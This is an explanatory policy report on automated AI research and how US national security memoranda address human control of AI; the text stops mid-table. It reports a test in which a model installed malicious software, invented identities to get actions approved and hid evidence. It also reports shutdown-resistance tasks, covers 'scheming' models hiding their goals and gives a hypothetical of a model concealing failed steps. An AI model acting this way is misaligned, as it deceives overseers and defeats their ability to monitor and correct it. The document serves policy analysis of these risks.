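# Automated AI research and human control in national security policy

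## What automated AI research is and what a security memorandum can do

Automated AI research and development (automated AI R&D) is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Engineers have long used software to build software, but research agents are newer. These are AI systems that plan and carry out research tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, with little supervision. Some of the largest AI companies are openly trying to build an agent that can do a researcher's whole job. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought in 2025 that one was "a few years away".

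Some officials and researchers fear that people will lose the ability to check and correct what automated AI research systems build. Two US presidents have set security policy on AI through national security memoranda, which are instructions to federal agencies. Nearly all automated AI research happens inside private companies, so a memorandum's effect on it depends largely on what the memorandum can make a company do.

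### Building a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Work on one starts with ideas about data, network design or training methods. Researchers write the code to try an idea and collect or generate the data it needs. They run experiments, mostly on small models because those cost less, and analyse the results. The ideas that do well go into a full-scale training run, in which thousands of processors adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. The developer then tests what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Researchers draw on the results for ideas for the next model. Chan and colleagues also count safety and security research as AI R&D, so by their definition an agent that writes tests for dangerous behaviour is automating AI research.

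Suppose a team suspects that a model would get better at mathematics if its training data included more worked solutions. A research agent given this question in a paragraph can write the program that gathers or generates the solutions, train a dozen small models on different proportions of them, restart the runs that crash, plot the scores and draft a recommendation. The team chose the question and still has to decide whether to use the result in a full-scale run that costs many millions of dollars. Somebody also has to check that the gain is real, because if a few of the test questions slipped into the new training data, the scores will rise even though the model is no better at mathematics.

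The evidence that AI can take over a stage of AI research is much better for some stages than for others. It is strongest for coding, where scores on programming tests have climbed quickly and most developers have adopted AI tools. It is thin for supervising large training runs, where engineers rely on rules of thumb and step in as problems appear; Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI does this. For choosing ideas, they cite an early experiment by Wen and colleagues in 2025, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks and in some cases beat human experts, though this is much easier than coming up with an idea worth testing.

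### Degrees of automation

Automation can mean anything from asking an AI system for hypotheses to deploying teams of AI systems that carry out every stage of research. Three points on that range matter for policy.

With AI assistance, a researcher does the work but gives the AI parts of it, such as writing a function or drawing a chart, and can check each part before using it. In delegated research, AI does most of the work under human direction. People pick the question, set the budget and judge the result, as the team in the mathematics example does, but they no longer read every line of code or watch every run. In AI-directed research, AI systems choose the questions, divide up the computing power and decide which results to build on. People may still approve the largest decisions or may only receive reports.

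The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to which of these a company has reached. AI generates half of the new code at Google, according to a company figure that Chan and colleagues cite. AI could write all of a laboratory's code while staff still chose every experiment. An AI system that allocated the computing budget would be directing research even if people typed all the code.

### Self-improvement, oversight and control

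Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then contributes more to building the next generation. The loop could run fast because a company with enough computing power can run many copies of an automated researcher at once, day and night. A shortage of computing power could slow it, as could the difficulty of fitting AI into an organisation's work. Researchers can use growth models to study whether progress would speed up or peter out under those limits.

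Politicians often include the absence of human control in what they mean by recursive self-improvement (RSI). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, described RSI to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 as AI advancing towards "systems that could build themselves without human control", according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. But RSI can happen with people approving every step, and delegating research to AI is enough to start it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) kept the two ideas separate in a letter that Burnham cited. It judged that the prospect of recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in ...", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

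Human oversight is people's practical ability to know what an AI system is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it. Chan and colleagues define it similarly, as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The ability to shut a system down is of limited use to an engineer who cannot tell when to do it. Chan and colleagues also caution that a company may have the experts and monitoring tools but not use them, because checking takes time and money or because nobody bothers.

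Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably correct or stop AI systems. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* recounts a UK AISI test in which Mythos, an Anthropic model, tried to install malicious software, invented identities to get its actions approved and rewrote files to hide the evidence, all without specific instructions to do so. This was alarming, but it was not a loss of control, because the researchers could still halt the test and did so after about an hour. The fear concerns systems that people could no longer halt. In a House of Lords debate carried by Westminster Brief, a speaker quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on future autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", and UK AISI on a worst case in which the loss would be irreversible.

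Internal use is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones. Much of automated AI R&D is internal use, since a company can use its newest model to develop the successor before releasing either. A rule that takes effect when a model goes on sale therefore comes late, because the model may already have spent months writing code and running experiments inside the company.

### Memorandum, executive order and statute

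A national security memorandum is a written directive from the president to the heads of federal departments and agencies. The president can use it to assign tasks, set deadlines and tell agencies how to test and buy AI systems. It may have a classified annex. Administrations use different initials for these memoranda, such as NSM and NSPM. President Biden issued NSM-25 on 24 October 2024, and it provided for tests of whether a model could help build other models. President Trump issued NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, which requires AI systems in national security use to be controllable. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the later memorandum "rescinds and replaces" the earlier one. NSM-25 had lasted less than twenty months, and Congress had no vote on adopting or rescinding it.

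An executive order is also a directive from the president, and a later president can revoke it as easily as a security memorandum. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in 2000 that the two have the same legal force. The main difference is that the government publishes executive orders in its daily journal, the Federal Register, while a security memorandum may stay partly or wholly secret. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register printed it three days later.

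A president cannot use either form to command a private laboratory on his own authority. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The Supreme Court ruled, in what is still the leading case, that he could not do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution. But an order can bind a company where Congress has already delegated the power. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers of the largest models report on their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

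Without a statute, a president can only ask developers to cooperate. Executive Order 14409 "encourages" them to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026); earlier drafts had set 90 days. Companies can decline without breaking the law. Even full cooperation would leave internal use largely unaffected, because the 30 days are counted back from the release date, and a model that is never released has no such date.

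A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. Congress can use one to impose duties directly on private companies, set penalties and create a regulator to enforce them. The duties stay in force under later presidents unless Congress repeals them or a court strikes them down. Of the three instruments, only a statute can compel a laboratory that has no dealings with the government, either by imposing the duty itself or by giving the president the power to impose it.

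A memorandum can influence companies indirectly, because agencies buy from them. According to the White House's summary of NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. An agency can write that requirement into a contract, and a laboratory that wants the contract has to accept it. This gives agencies leverage over the product the government buys, but much less over the research agents that the laboratory runs on its own computers to build its next model, unless the laboratory agrees to terms that cover them too.

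### The official name for AI, and the agencies involved

On 29 September 2026 Trump made "super intelligence" the official federal term for AI. His order tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) gives its number as Executive Order 14434. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump had tried out the idea a week earlier at the United Nations, where he complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

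The order changes vocabulary. According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, it covers only non-statutory documents, leaves existing regulations and contracts unchanged, and gives the new term the definition that federal law already gives artificial intelligence. As Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains, that definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, so it includes spam filters as well as frontier models. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. The existing definition applies until a later presidential action or an Act of Congress supersedes it.

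Researchers were already using "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities in many ways. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out that this meaning clashes with the federal use of "super intelligence". A federal document from after September 2026 that uses the term may be referring to an ordinary chatbot.

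The Commerce Department's AI testing body and a centre at the National Security Agency now have "Super Intelligence" in their names. They are two of the four government bodies that recur in this field:

- **AISI, later CAISI**, is the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, a change that MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* covered. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
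- **The National Security Agency's AI Security Center** works with industry to protect AI systems from attack and theft. The agency, which handles signals intelligence and the security of classified networks, now calls it the Super Intelligence Security Center, as NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* shows.
- **The Director of National Intelligence** oversees the US intelligence agencies. Trump gave the holder of the post, Jay Clayton, the added job of coordinating federal AI policy in October 2026, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.
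- **UK AISI** opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and now has "Security" in its name instead. The British government announced its move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). It tests frontier models, often before release, but has no power to approve or ban them.

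## The 2024 memorandum and its test for models that can build other models

In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, President Biden told AISI to test whether new frontier models could build other models with dangerous abilities. The instruction takes up about ten words of a 21-page document, which deals mainly with keeping America's lead in AI and getting security agencies to use it. Biden's three aims were to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use AI for national security with safeguards, and to help build international rules. The testing falls under the first aim.

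### What the clause covers

Section 3.3(e)(i) gave AISI 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. AISI was to assess whether a model could:

- aid offensive cyber operations;
- accelerate the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- autonomously carry out malicious behaviour;
- "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities";
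- give rise to other risks that AISI identified.

"Such capabilities" refers to cyber operations, weapons and malicious behaviour, so the clause concerns automation as a way for dangerous abilities to spread. Suppose a model cannot write working malware, but can collect examples of malware, train a smaller model on them and run that model on a rented server. A tester who only asked the first model for malware would miss this. Under the clause, the tester also has to check for the indirect route.

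In the clause, Biden did not mention the speed of AI research or the loss of human oversight. A model whose successors had none of the listed abilities would fall outside the literal wording, even if it let a company do a year's research in a month or wrote so much of the training code that staff stopped reading it. In the memorandum's opening section, Biden attributed recent progress to better algorithms, more efficient hardware, more investment and more training data, but did not include AI systems that do research.

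The verbs also differ. A model only had to "aid" cyber operations or "accelerate" weapons work to be of concern, but it had to "automate" the building of other models. On a strict reading, a model that did half of the engineers' work on a hacking system would not meet the test for building other models.

AISI could have read its instructions more broadly. It was free to add other risks, and could have included weakened oversight. Frontier models are also general-purpose, and models that program well tend to hack well. A research agent that could build the next frontier model would probably be building one that is good at hacking, so the clause would cover most automated frontier research. But such a test would measure only whether the model can do the work, not how much faster the company was moving as a result or whether its staff could still check the output.

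### Testing and reporting

In section 3.3(c), Biden made AISI the main government contact for AI developers and told the Commerce Department to build a lasting capacity to lead unclassified safety tests before release. These tests had to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". Biden did not define the last term, but it usually means how far a system can act without human direction, so it would include tests of research agents. In *Noteworthy* (2024), an annotated copy of the memorandum from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), CNAS researcher Caleb Withers described a permanent testing capacity as a more sustained approach than the many one-off reports in the 2023 executive order.

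AISI had to share its findings with the National Security Adviser, other agencies as appropriate and the model's developer. If AISI or another agency decided that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer and recommend what to do, but it could not order the developer to delay the release.

AISI also had to report to the President within 270 days, by 21 July 2025, and at least once a year after that. Each report had to cover what the tests had found, whether any problems needed fixing and how well the fixes worked. Each report also had to assess the test methods. Biden did not require AISI to publish these reports.

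For several risks, Biden ordered classified testing too, which can draw on secret information about weapons and adversaries.

| Risk | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AISI | National Security Agency, to be able to test within 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Department of Energy | Department of Energy, to be able to test within 120 days |
| Chemical and biological weapons | AISI | Departments of Energy and Homeland Security with AISI; plan due within 210 days |
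| Automated development of dangerous models | AISI | None assigned in the public text |

A plausible reason for the gap in the last row is that a classified test of research automation would have had less secret material to draw on than tests on other national security subjects. Withers pointed out that governments hold much of the specialised data on those subjects, which classified tests can use, but the expertise on AI research is mostly in private companies, as Biden acknowledged in the memorandum. The gap left only AISI with the job of measuring automation. The memorandum also has a classified annex, which may contain more about automation.

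Biden separately told AISI to write guidance for developers on testing their own models. The topics he listed included measuring whether a model could help with biological and chemical weapons or automate cyberattacks, but not whether it could automate AI development.

### Human control in the related documents

Biden had addressed human control more directly a year earlier, in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order's term for the most worrying systems was "dual-use foundation model". This meant a widely applicable model, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), that was good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could easily modify to be good at them. Biden gave three examples of what such a model might do:

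- make it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

The order required any company developing a model that met this definition to tell the government about current and planned training, the security of the model's weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, companies also had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could copy itself. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup>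 computing operations.

The duties in the 2023 order began with training, so they covered models that a company had not released, while the voluntary tests in NSM-25 were tied to release. But the order's red-team topics did not include the automation of AI research.

Officials and analysts saw AI evading human control as a distant prospect. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, called it an "as-yet speculative risk" in a note to its *Glossary* for a report on models that anyone can download. NTIA reasoned that AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. Paul Scharre of CNAS (2023) considered all three of the order's examples "somewhat speculative", though he thought the best models already showed early signs of them.

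NSM-25 came with the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which covers how security agencies should use AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, the framework has three categories of use: prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses that affect federal personnel. One prohibition barred agencies from removing people from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. For high-impact uses, Biden required agencies to test and monitor their systems and to set requirements for human training and oversight. In the memorandum itself, he wrote that military use of AI must stay within a "responsible human chain of command and control".

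These rules apply to officials who use AI. The entry *National Security Memorandum on AI* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the framework as applying primarily to government rather than the private sector. A company could let research agents work for weeks without human approval and not break any of the framework's rules.

### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

AISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published joint tests of two models in late 2024. The first was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. Biden signed NSM-25 two days later, so AISI had started this kind of testing without the memorandum. The second was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December.

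In their report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave two reasons for testing AI-development skills. The first, which also underlies the clause, was that a model that doesn't help with cyberattacks might still help somebody build one that does. The second, which the clause omits, was that AI development was changing so fast that it was hard to build a reliable science of AI safety, and AI systems were becoming more useful to the people developing them.

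The testers ran each model as an agent. The model proposed a command, the testers' software ran it on an isolated computer and returned the output, and the model then chose its next command. This continued until the model submitted an answer or reached a limit.

AISI used nine problems from MLAgentBench, a public collection of machine-learning tasks. In one, the agent had to train a program to identify sea creatures in underwater photographs. In another, it had to make a language model run faster. AISI scored the starting solution as 0% and the best human entry on a public leaderboard as 100%. For problems without a leaderboard, it set 100% at the highest possible score.

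UK AISI measured its tasks by how long they took a human expert. The software tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, took between five minutes and an hour. The machine-learning tasks took longer. Fixing the bugs in a training run took one to two hours, and writing an efficient program to remove duplicates from a dataset took about six.

| Test | Human reference | Sonnet, first report | Sonnet, second report | o1, second report |
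|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI machine-learning problems | Best human entry = 100% | 57% | 49% | 48% |
| UK AISI software engineering | 5 minutes to 1 hour of expert time | 66% | 67% | 50% |
| UK AISI machine learning | 1 to 6 hours of expert time | 5% | 2% | 2% |

Neither model was close to automating AI research. They could often do short programming jobs but almost always failed at machine-learning work that took an expert more than an hour. UK AISI also read some of Sonnet's attempts to remove the duplicates and found that it often submitted the first reasonable solution instead of running experiments, and that it did not test its programs on a small part of the data first.

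The scores were too imprecise to rank similar models. Sonnet scored 57% on AISI's problems, which was not a statistically significant improvement on its predecessor's average of 46%. Sonnet's score was eight points lower in the second report, for which AISI had changed the limits on each attempt and averaged over eight problems instead of nine.

The models scored much higher when repeated attempts were counted. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that o1 averaged 48% per attempt, but 81% when they counted only the best of its ten attempts at each problem. The second figure matters for AI development because a developer who can easily check results can run an agent ten times and keep the best answer. The testers also spent far less than it would have cost to pay people to do the tasks, and their early version of o1 had trouble using software tools. Both facts suggest that the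 models could have done better.

One of UK AISI's tasks for o1 was more relevant to human control. The agent had to ensure that a program would write a particular value to a file after the testers had shut the agent down, even if an adversary tried to stop the program. o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts and Sonnet in 21%. Because the testers assigned this task, the results measured skill and were not evidence that either model would resist a shutdown on its own initiative.

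None of the AI-development tasks required a model to build a dangerous model, so the results were only indirect evidence on the question in the clause. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency reviewed records of o1's attempts at hacking tasks, but the report mentions no similar outside review of the AI-development results.

### From January 2025 to June 2026

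The reporting duties ended first, when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

NSM-25 remained formally in force but was weaker. It borrowed many of its definitions from the revoked order, and all its deadlines for testing models and reporting the results fell after Biden had left office. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS had warned in October 2024 that any deadline after 20 January would depend on the next administration. Since the yearly reports to the President did not have to be public, outsiders could not easily check whether AISI was still writing them.

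Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced AISI's new name, CAISI, on 3 June 2025 and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI still kept AISI's main functions. It remained the industry's main contact in government, made voluntary agreements with developers and led unclassified tests for national security risks.

Lutnick's department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Biden had listed the same risks in section 3.3(c), along with "system autonomy". CAISI could still test research agents, since the three risks were only examples, but autonomy was no longer a named priority.

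CAISI also gained work that Biden had kept away from AISI. Under NSM-25, an agency that wanted to use an AI system for national security was responsible for evaluating it. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI a part in setting standards for such systems, alongside the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence (Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, 2025). Pistillo and Stix, drawing on work by the testing organisation Apollo Research, urged agencies to check for "scheming", in which a model hides that its goals differ from those of its developers. They argued that such a model may be neither reliable nor governable, and could threaten national security.

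The partnership with Britain also continued, and in 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. When Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, CAISI and its voluntary agreements stayed in place, but there was no longer a presidential instruction to test whether models could build other dangerous models.

### Was the clause farsighted?

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites the clause as a sign that lawmakers and officials were paying more attention to automated AI research. The paper groups the clause with a California law that requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and with companies' policies on models that can speed up AI research.

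The timing supports this favourable view. When Biden signed the memorandum, the best models failed at almost all of UK AISI's longer machine-learning tasks, and a year earlier Scharre had called the evasion of human control speculative. Biden still put the ability to build models on the same list as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he wanted yearly reports from a permanent testing body. If AISI had kept using similar tests, the government would have had a record of how quickly research agents were improving.

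The clause's main weakness was that it depended on companies' consent and on their plans to release a model. Biden made the tests "subject to private sector cooperation", so a company could refuse, and a model it kept for its own researchers might never be tested. In April 2025, Clymer, Duan and colleagues noted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the US and British institutes assessed models only before external release and could not track systems that companies used internally. According to Pistillo, GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it.

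Clymer and colleagues also considered a wider set of dangers than Biden did. They worried that staff would lose track of how their AI systems were trained and tested as agents took over the work, and that AI abilities would improve too quickly for governments to respond. The clause addresses neither concern directly. It comes closest to a third, that attackers could steal AI software and use it to build more powerful systems without a team of skilled researchers. To give governments earlier warning, Clymer and colleagues suggested continuously testing models used internally, much as models were already tested before release.

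The clause called for testing an important ability, but the test was likely to come too late to help with oversight inside a company. A worrying result would only have led to a recommendation that the company could ignore.

Biden could have tried to add research automation to the topics companies already had to report on under the Defense Production Act. That requirement would have covered models still in training. But if he had added it on the day he signed NSM-25, Trump's revocation of the 2023 order would have ended it within three months.

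## The 2026 memorandum and its requirement that systems be controllable

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that their AI systems are controllable. His definition of controllability is close to human oversight, since people must be able to monitor and correct a system. But the requirement applies to agencies and the systems they use, so a laboratory that builds its next model with AI research agents has no duties under NSPM-11 for that work.

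The agencies are the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the intelligence agencies and any others with a national security role. Trump did not address the memorandum to the Commerce Secretary, and he did not assign any task in it to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body.

### The four pillars

Trump arranged the policy under four headings, which he called pillars:

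- Adoption: agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to using AI and give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay".
- Adaptation: agencies should fit commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers to their own needs. They may build their own where a commercial product would not be secure or suitable.
- Assurance: agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. They must test it, and they must prevent suppliers from being able to disable it.
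- Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are answerable for this.

Testing a new model thoroughly takes time, which can delay its adoption. Trump also wanted to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to security staff, but he did not explain what an agency should do if testing would make it fall behind.

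Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The phrase presumably covers Biden's framework for the use of AI by security agencies.

### What "controllable" means

Trump defined controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal workings so that it pursues chosen goals. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing when conditions change.

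Suppose an agency uses an AI system to find missile launchers in satellite images. The system is controllable if analysts can notice when it starts to miss launchers and then repair it or stop using it.

The definition is harder to apply to a research agent. The outcome of its work might be a new model with better test scores. Staff can monitor those scores without knowing whether test questions were in the training data. To judge the work, somebody has to read the code and check the experiments. Trump set no standard for how much people must be able to see, how quickly they must be able to step in, or who those people should be.

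A Senate panel approved more specific rules for autonomous weapons in 2026. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, human operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene or stop it. The system would also have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets.

Steerability depends more on the developer, who shapes most of a model's internal behaviour during training. An agency can give a finished model instructions or train it a little further, but it would need to know how the developer trained the model in order to judge how well that training had worked. Trump did not tell agencies to ask for that information.

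The requirement could cover some research agents, because agencies may also develop AI themselves. If the National Security Agency (NSA) used an agent to train a classified model, its staff would have to be able to monitor and correct the agent. A private laboratory using the same agent would have no such duty, even if it sold the resulting model to the NSA. The NSA would have to ensure that the finished model was controllable, but not that people had controlled the research that produced it.

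The public text contains nothing about automated AI R&D or about how laboratories build their models. Trump mentioned research and development only when discussing agencies' own research on the four properties and joint security work with companies. He did not replace the NSM-25 test for models that can build dangerous models.

### Provisions that could still bear on automated research

Officials could nonetheless address automated research under several of the memorandum's provisions. In section 5(d), Trump told agencies to prioritise research on technologies that make AI more reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Methods for detecting deception by a model or safely interrupting an agent would fit that description. If the agencies shared these methods, laboratories could use them on their own research agents. But Trump set no deadline or budget for the research and put no agency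 in charge of it.

Section 5(e) calls for a joint strategy on AI risk management and assurance from the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the NSA director, to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the country's most critical AI systems. In computer security, these terms mean keeping information secret, preventing unauthorised changes and keeping a system running. An AI agent that rewrote the software that monitors it would threaten integrity just as a hacker would, so the strategy could cover both, but it could also be limited to hackers.

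Under section 5(f), the same officials must produce standard methods for testing AI. These would help in judging research agents if they included long tasks that an agent carries out alone. Section 4(b) provides for an AI test range, as part of a plan to give agencies more computing power. Research agents need a lot of computing power and an isolated network, and the range could offer both. Trump specified only that the range should serve "national security use cases", and it depends on money from Congress.

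Section 4(c) requires agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and from malicious distillation, in which an outsider trains a model on the answers of a better one. Agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, join red-team exercises and improve data-centre security. These measures could reduce the risk, raised by Clymer and colleagues in 2025, that thieves would use stolen AI to build more powerful systems. They would not require companies to disclose how much of their research they had delegated to AI.

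In section 4(e), Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens US security. A Chinese laboratory's progress in automating research could easily qualify. The public text therefore gives US agencies a clearer instruction to find out about automated research in China than in the United States.

The government is also starting to use research agents through the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The programme is meant to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models and agents that can test hypotheses and automate research in fields including fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. In section 4(d) of NSPM-11, Trump told the Energy Secretary to use the mission to develop ways of applying AI to national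 security, including with private partners.

An agent that speeds up fusion research automates science but not AI R&D, and its discoveries do not make the next agent better. The difference narrows if agents design AI chips or improve the programs that train the mission's own models. The controllability requirement would apply to agents the department adopted for national security work, but section 4(d) contains no separate tests or limits for them.

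Trump also ordered a classified annex, due within 90 days. It may contain instructions on automated research, though these too would bind only agencies.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the rule against disabling systems

The rule on suppliers is the provision most likely to affect how a developer maintains a model it has sold. Agencies must ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that American personnel depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Council on Foreign Relations fellows Nguyen and Horowitz connect the rule to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

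Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use them for "all lawful purposes". The confrontation took place during contract negotiations in February 2026, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), written for the Arms Control Association. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The designation essentially barred the company from federal contracts, though many agencies kept using Claude in some way. The dispute was in federal court when Klare wrote in September.

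The Pentagon turned to other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet.

Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the dispute raises two questions: who controls a system once it is in use, and what the government may lawfully do with it. Trump answered the first question in the government's favour. Nguyen thinks it is still unresolved whether the laboratory, the president, the courts or Congress should set the limits on use.

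The rule covers what a supplier is able to do, so a promise not to interfere may not be enough. An agency might have to run the model on its own computers, where the supplier cannot reach it. The wording is also ambiguous about what government approval can excuse. It might excuse only a modification, in which case a supplier could never keep the ability to disable a system. The White House interpreted the rule less strictly in its fact sheet, which said that a supplier could disable, degrade or modify a system with prior approval.

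Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. They may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the targets as companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording would not cover a single refusal, which is not a repeated pattern, but it could cover conduct contrary to any of the four pillars, not just limits on use.

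### Could the rule delay a repair?

Suppose a company finds that one of its models hides failed steps when it reports on its work. The company retrains the model and wants to replace the faulty version everywhere. It can update its commercial service on its own authority, but before changing a system that soldiers depend on, it would have to tell the government and get approval if the change was material.

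The rule could therefore slow a repair. Trump did not define "materially modify", name the official who gives approval, set a time limit or make an exception for emergencies. The waivers allow an agency to keep a contract with a company that has broken the policy, but they do not speed up approval of a repair.

The extra delay may be small on a classified network that the company cannot reach, because the agency has to install the new version anyway. A check is also worthwhile because retraining can fix one fault and cause another, and an attacker inside the company could disguise sabotage as an update. An agency could reduce the delay by approving certain urgent repairs in advance and writing a duty to report faults into the contract, both of which NSPM-11 permits but does not require.

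The case is harder if the company concludes that the model is too dangerous to keep running. Under the rule, the company should not be able to switch it off on its own. The agency has to decide, and it may be in the middle of an operation that depends on the model. Nguyen takes the assurance standard to mean that a system is "severable the moment it goes wrong", but this works only if somebody at the agency can recognize the problem. The developer often has better evidence, since it knows how it trained the model and can see faults that other customers report.

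People remain in control under both arrangements, but they are not the same people. The government gains protection against a supplier withdrawing a system for commercial or political reasons, but it gives up an independent way to stop the system in an emergency, which would matter most if the government's own monitoring were poor.

It is also unclear how the rule applies to a model whose developer trained it to refuse some requests. A natural reading is that an agency accepts the model's known refusals when it buys the model, and that the rule concerns later interference. An official could also argue, less naturally, that the company had kept a way to "prevent use" of the system, in which case a safeguard against misuse might break the policy.

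The rule does not apply to the copies that a laboratory uses for its own research, but it could become a modest check on automated development. If research agents allowed a company to produce new versions every week, a federal official would still have to approve each material change to a system in military use. How much this helped would depend on whether the official had the time and skill to examine the changes.

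The Pentagon has a more explicit rule for software. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires its developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical for security or safety. Teams must also record which models and versions they used to generate or test software. The instruction requires human oversight of AI-assisted development, but it covers the Pentagon's software and not the training of frontier models by private laboratories.

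### The two memoranda compared

Biden relied on a civilian body to test models with their developers' consent. Under Trump's memorandum, security agencies test models themselves and can make testing a condition of a contract.

| | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
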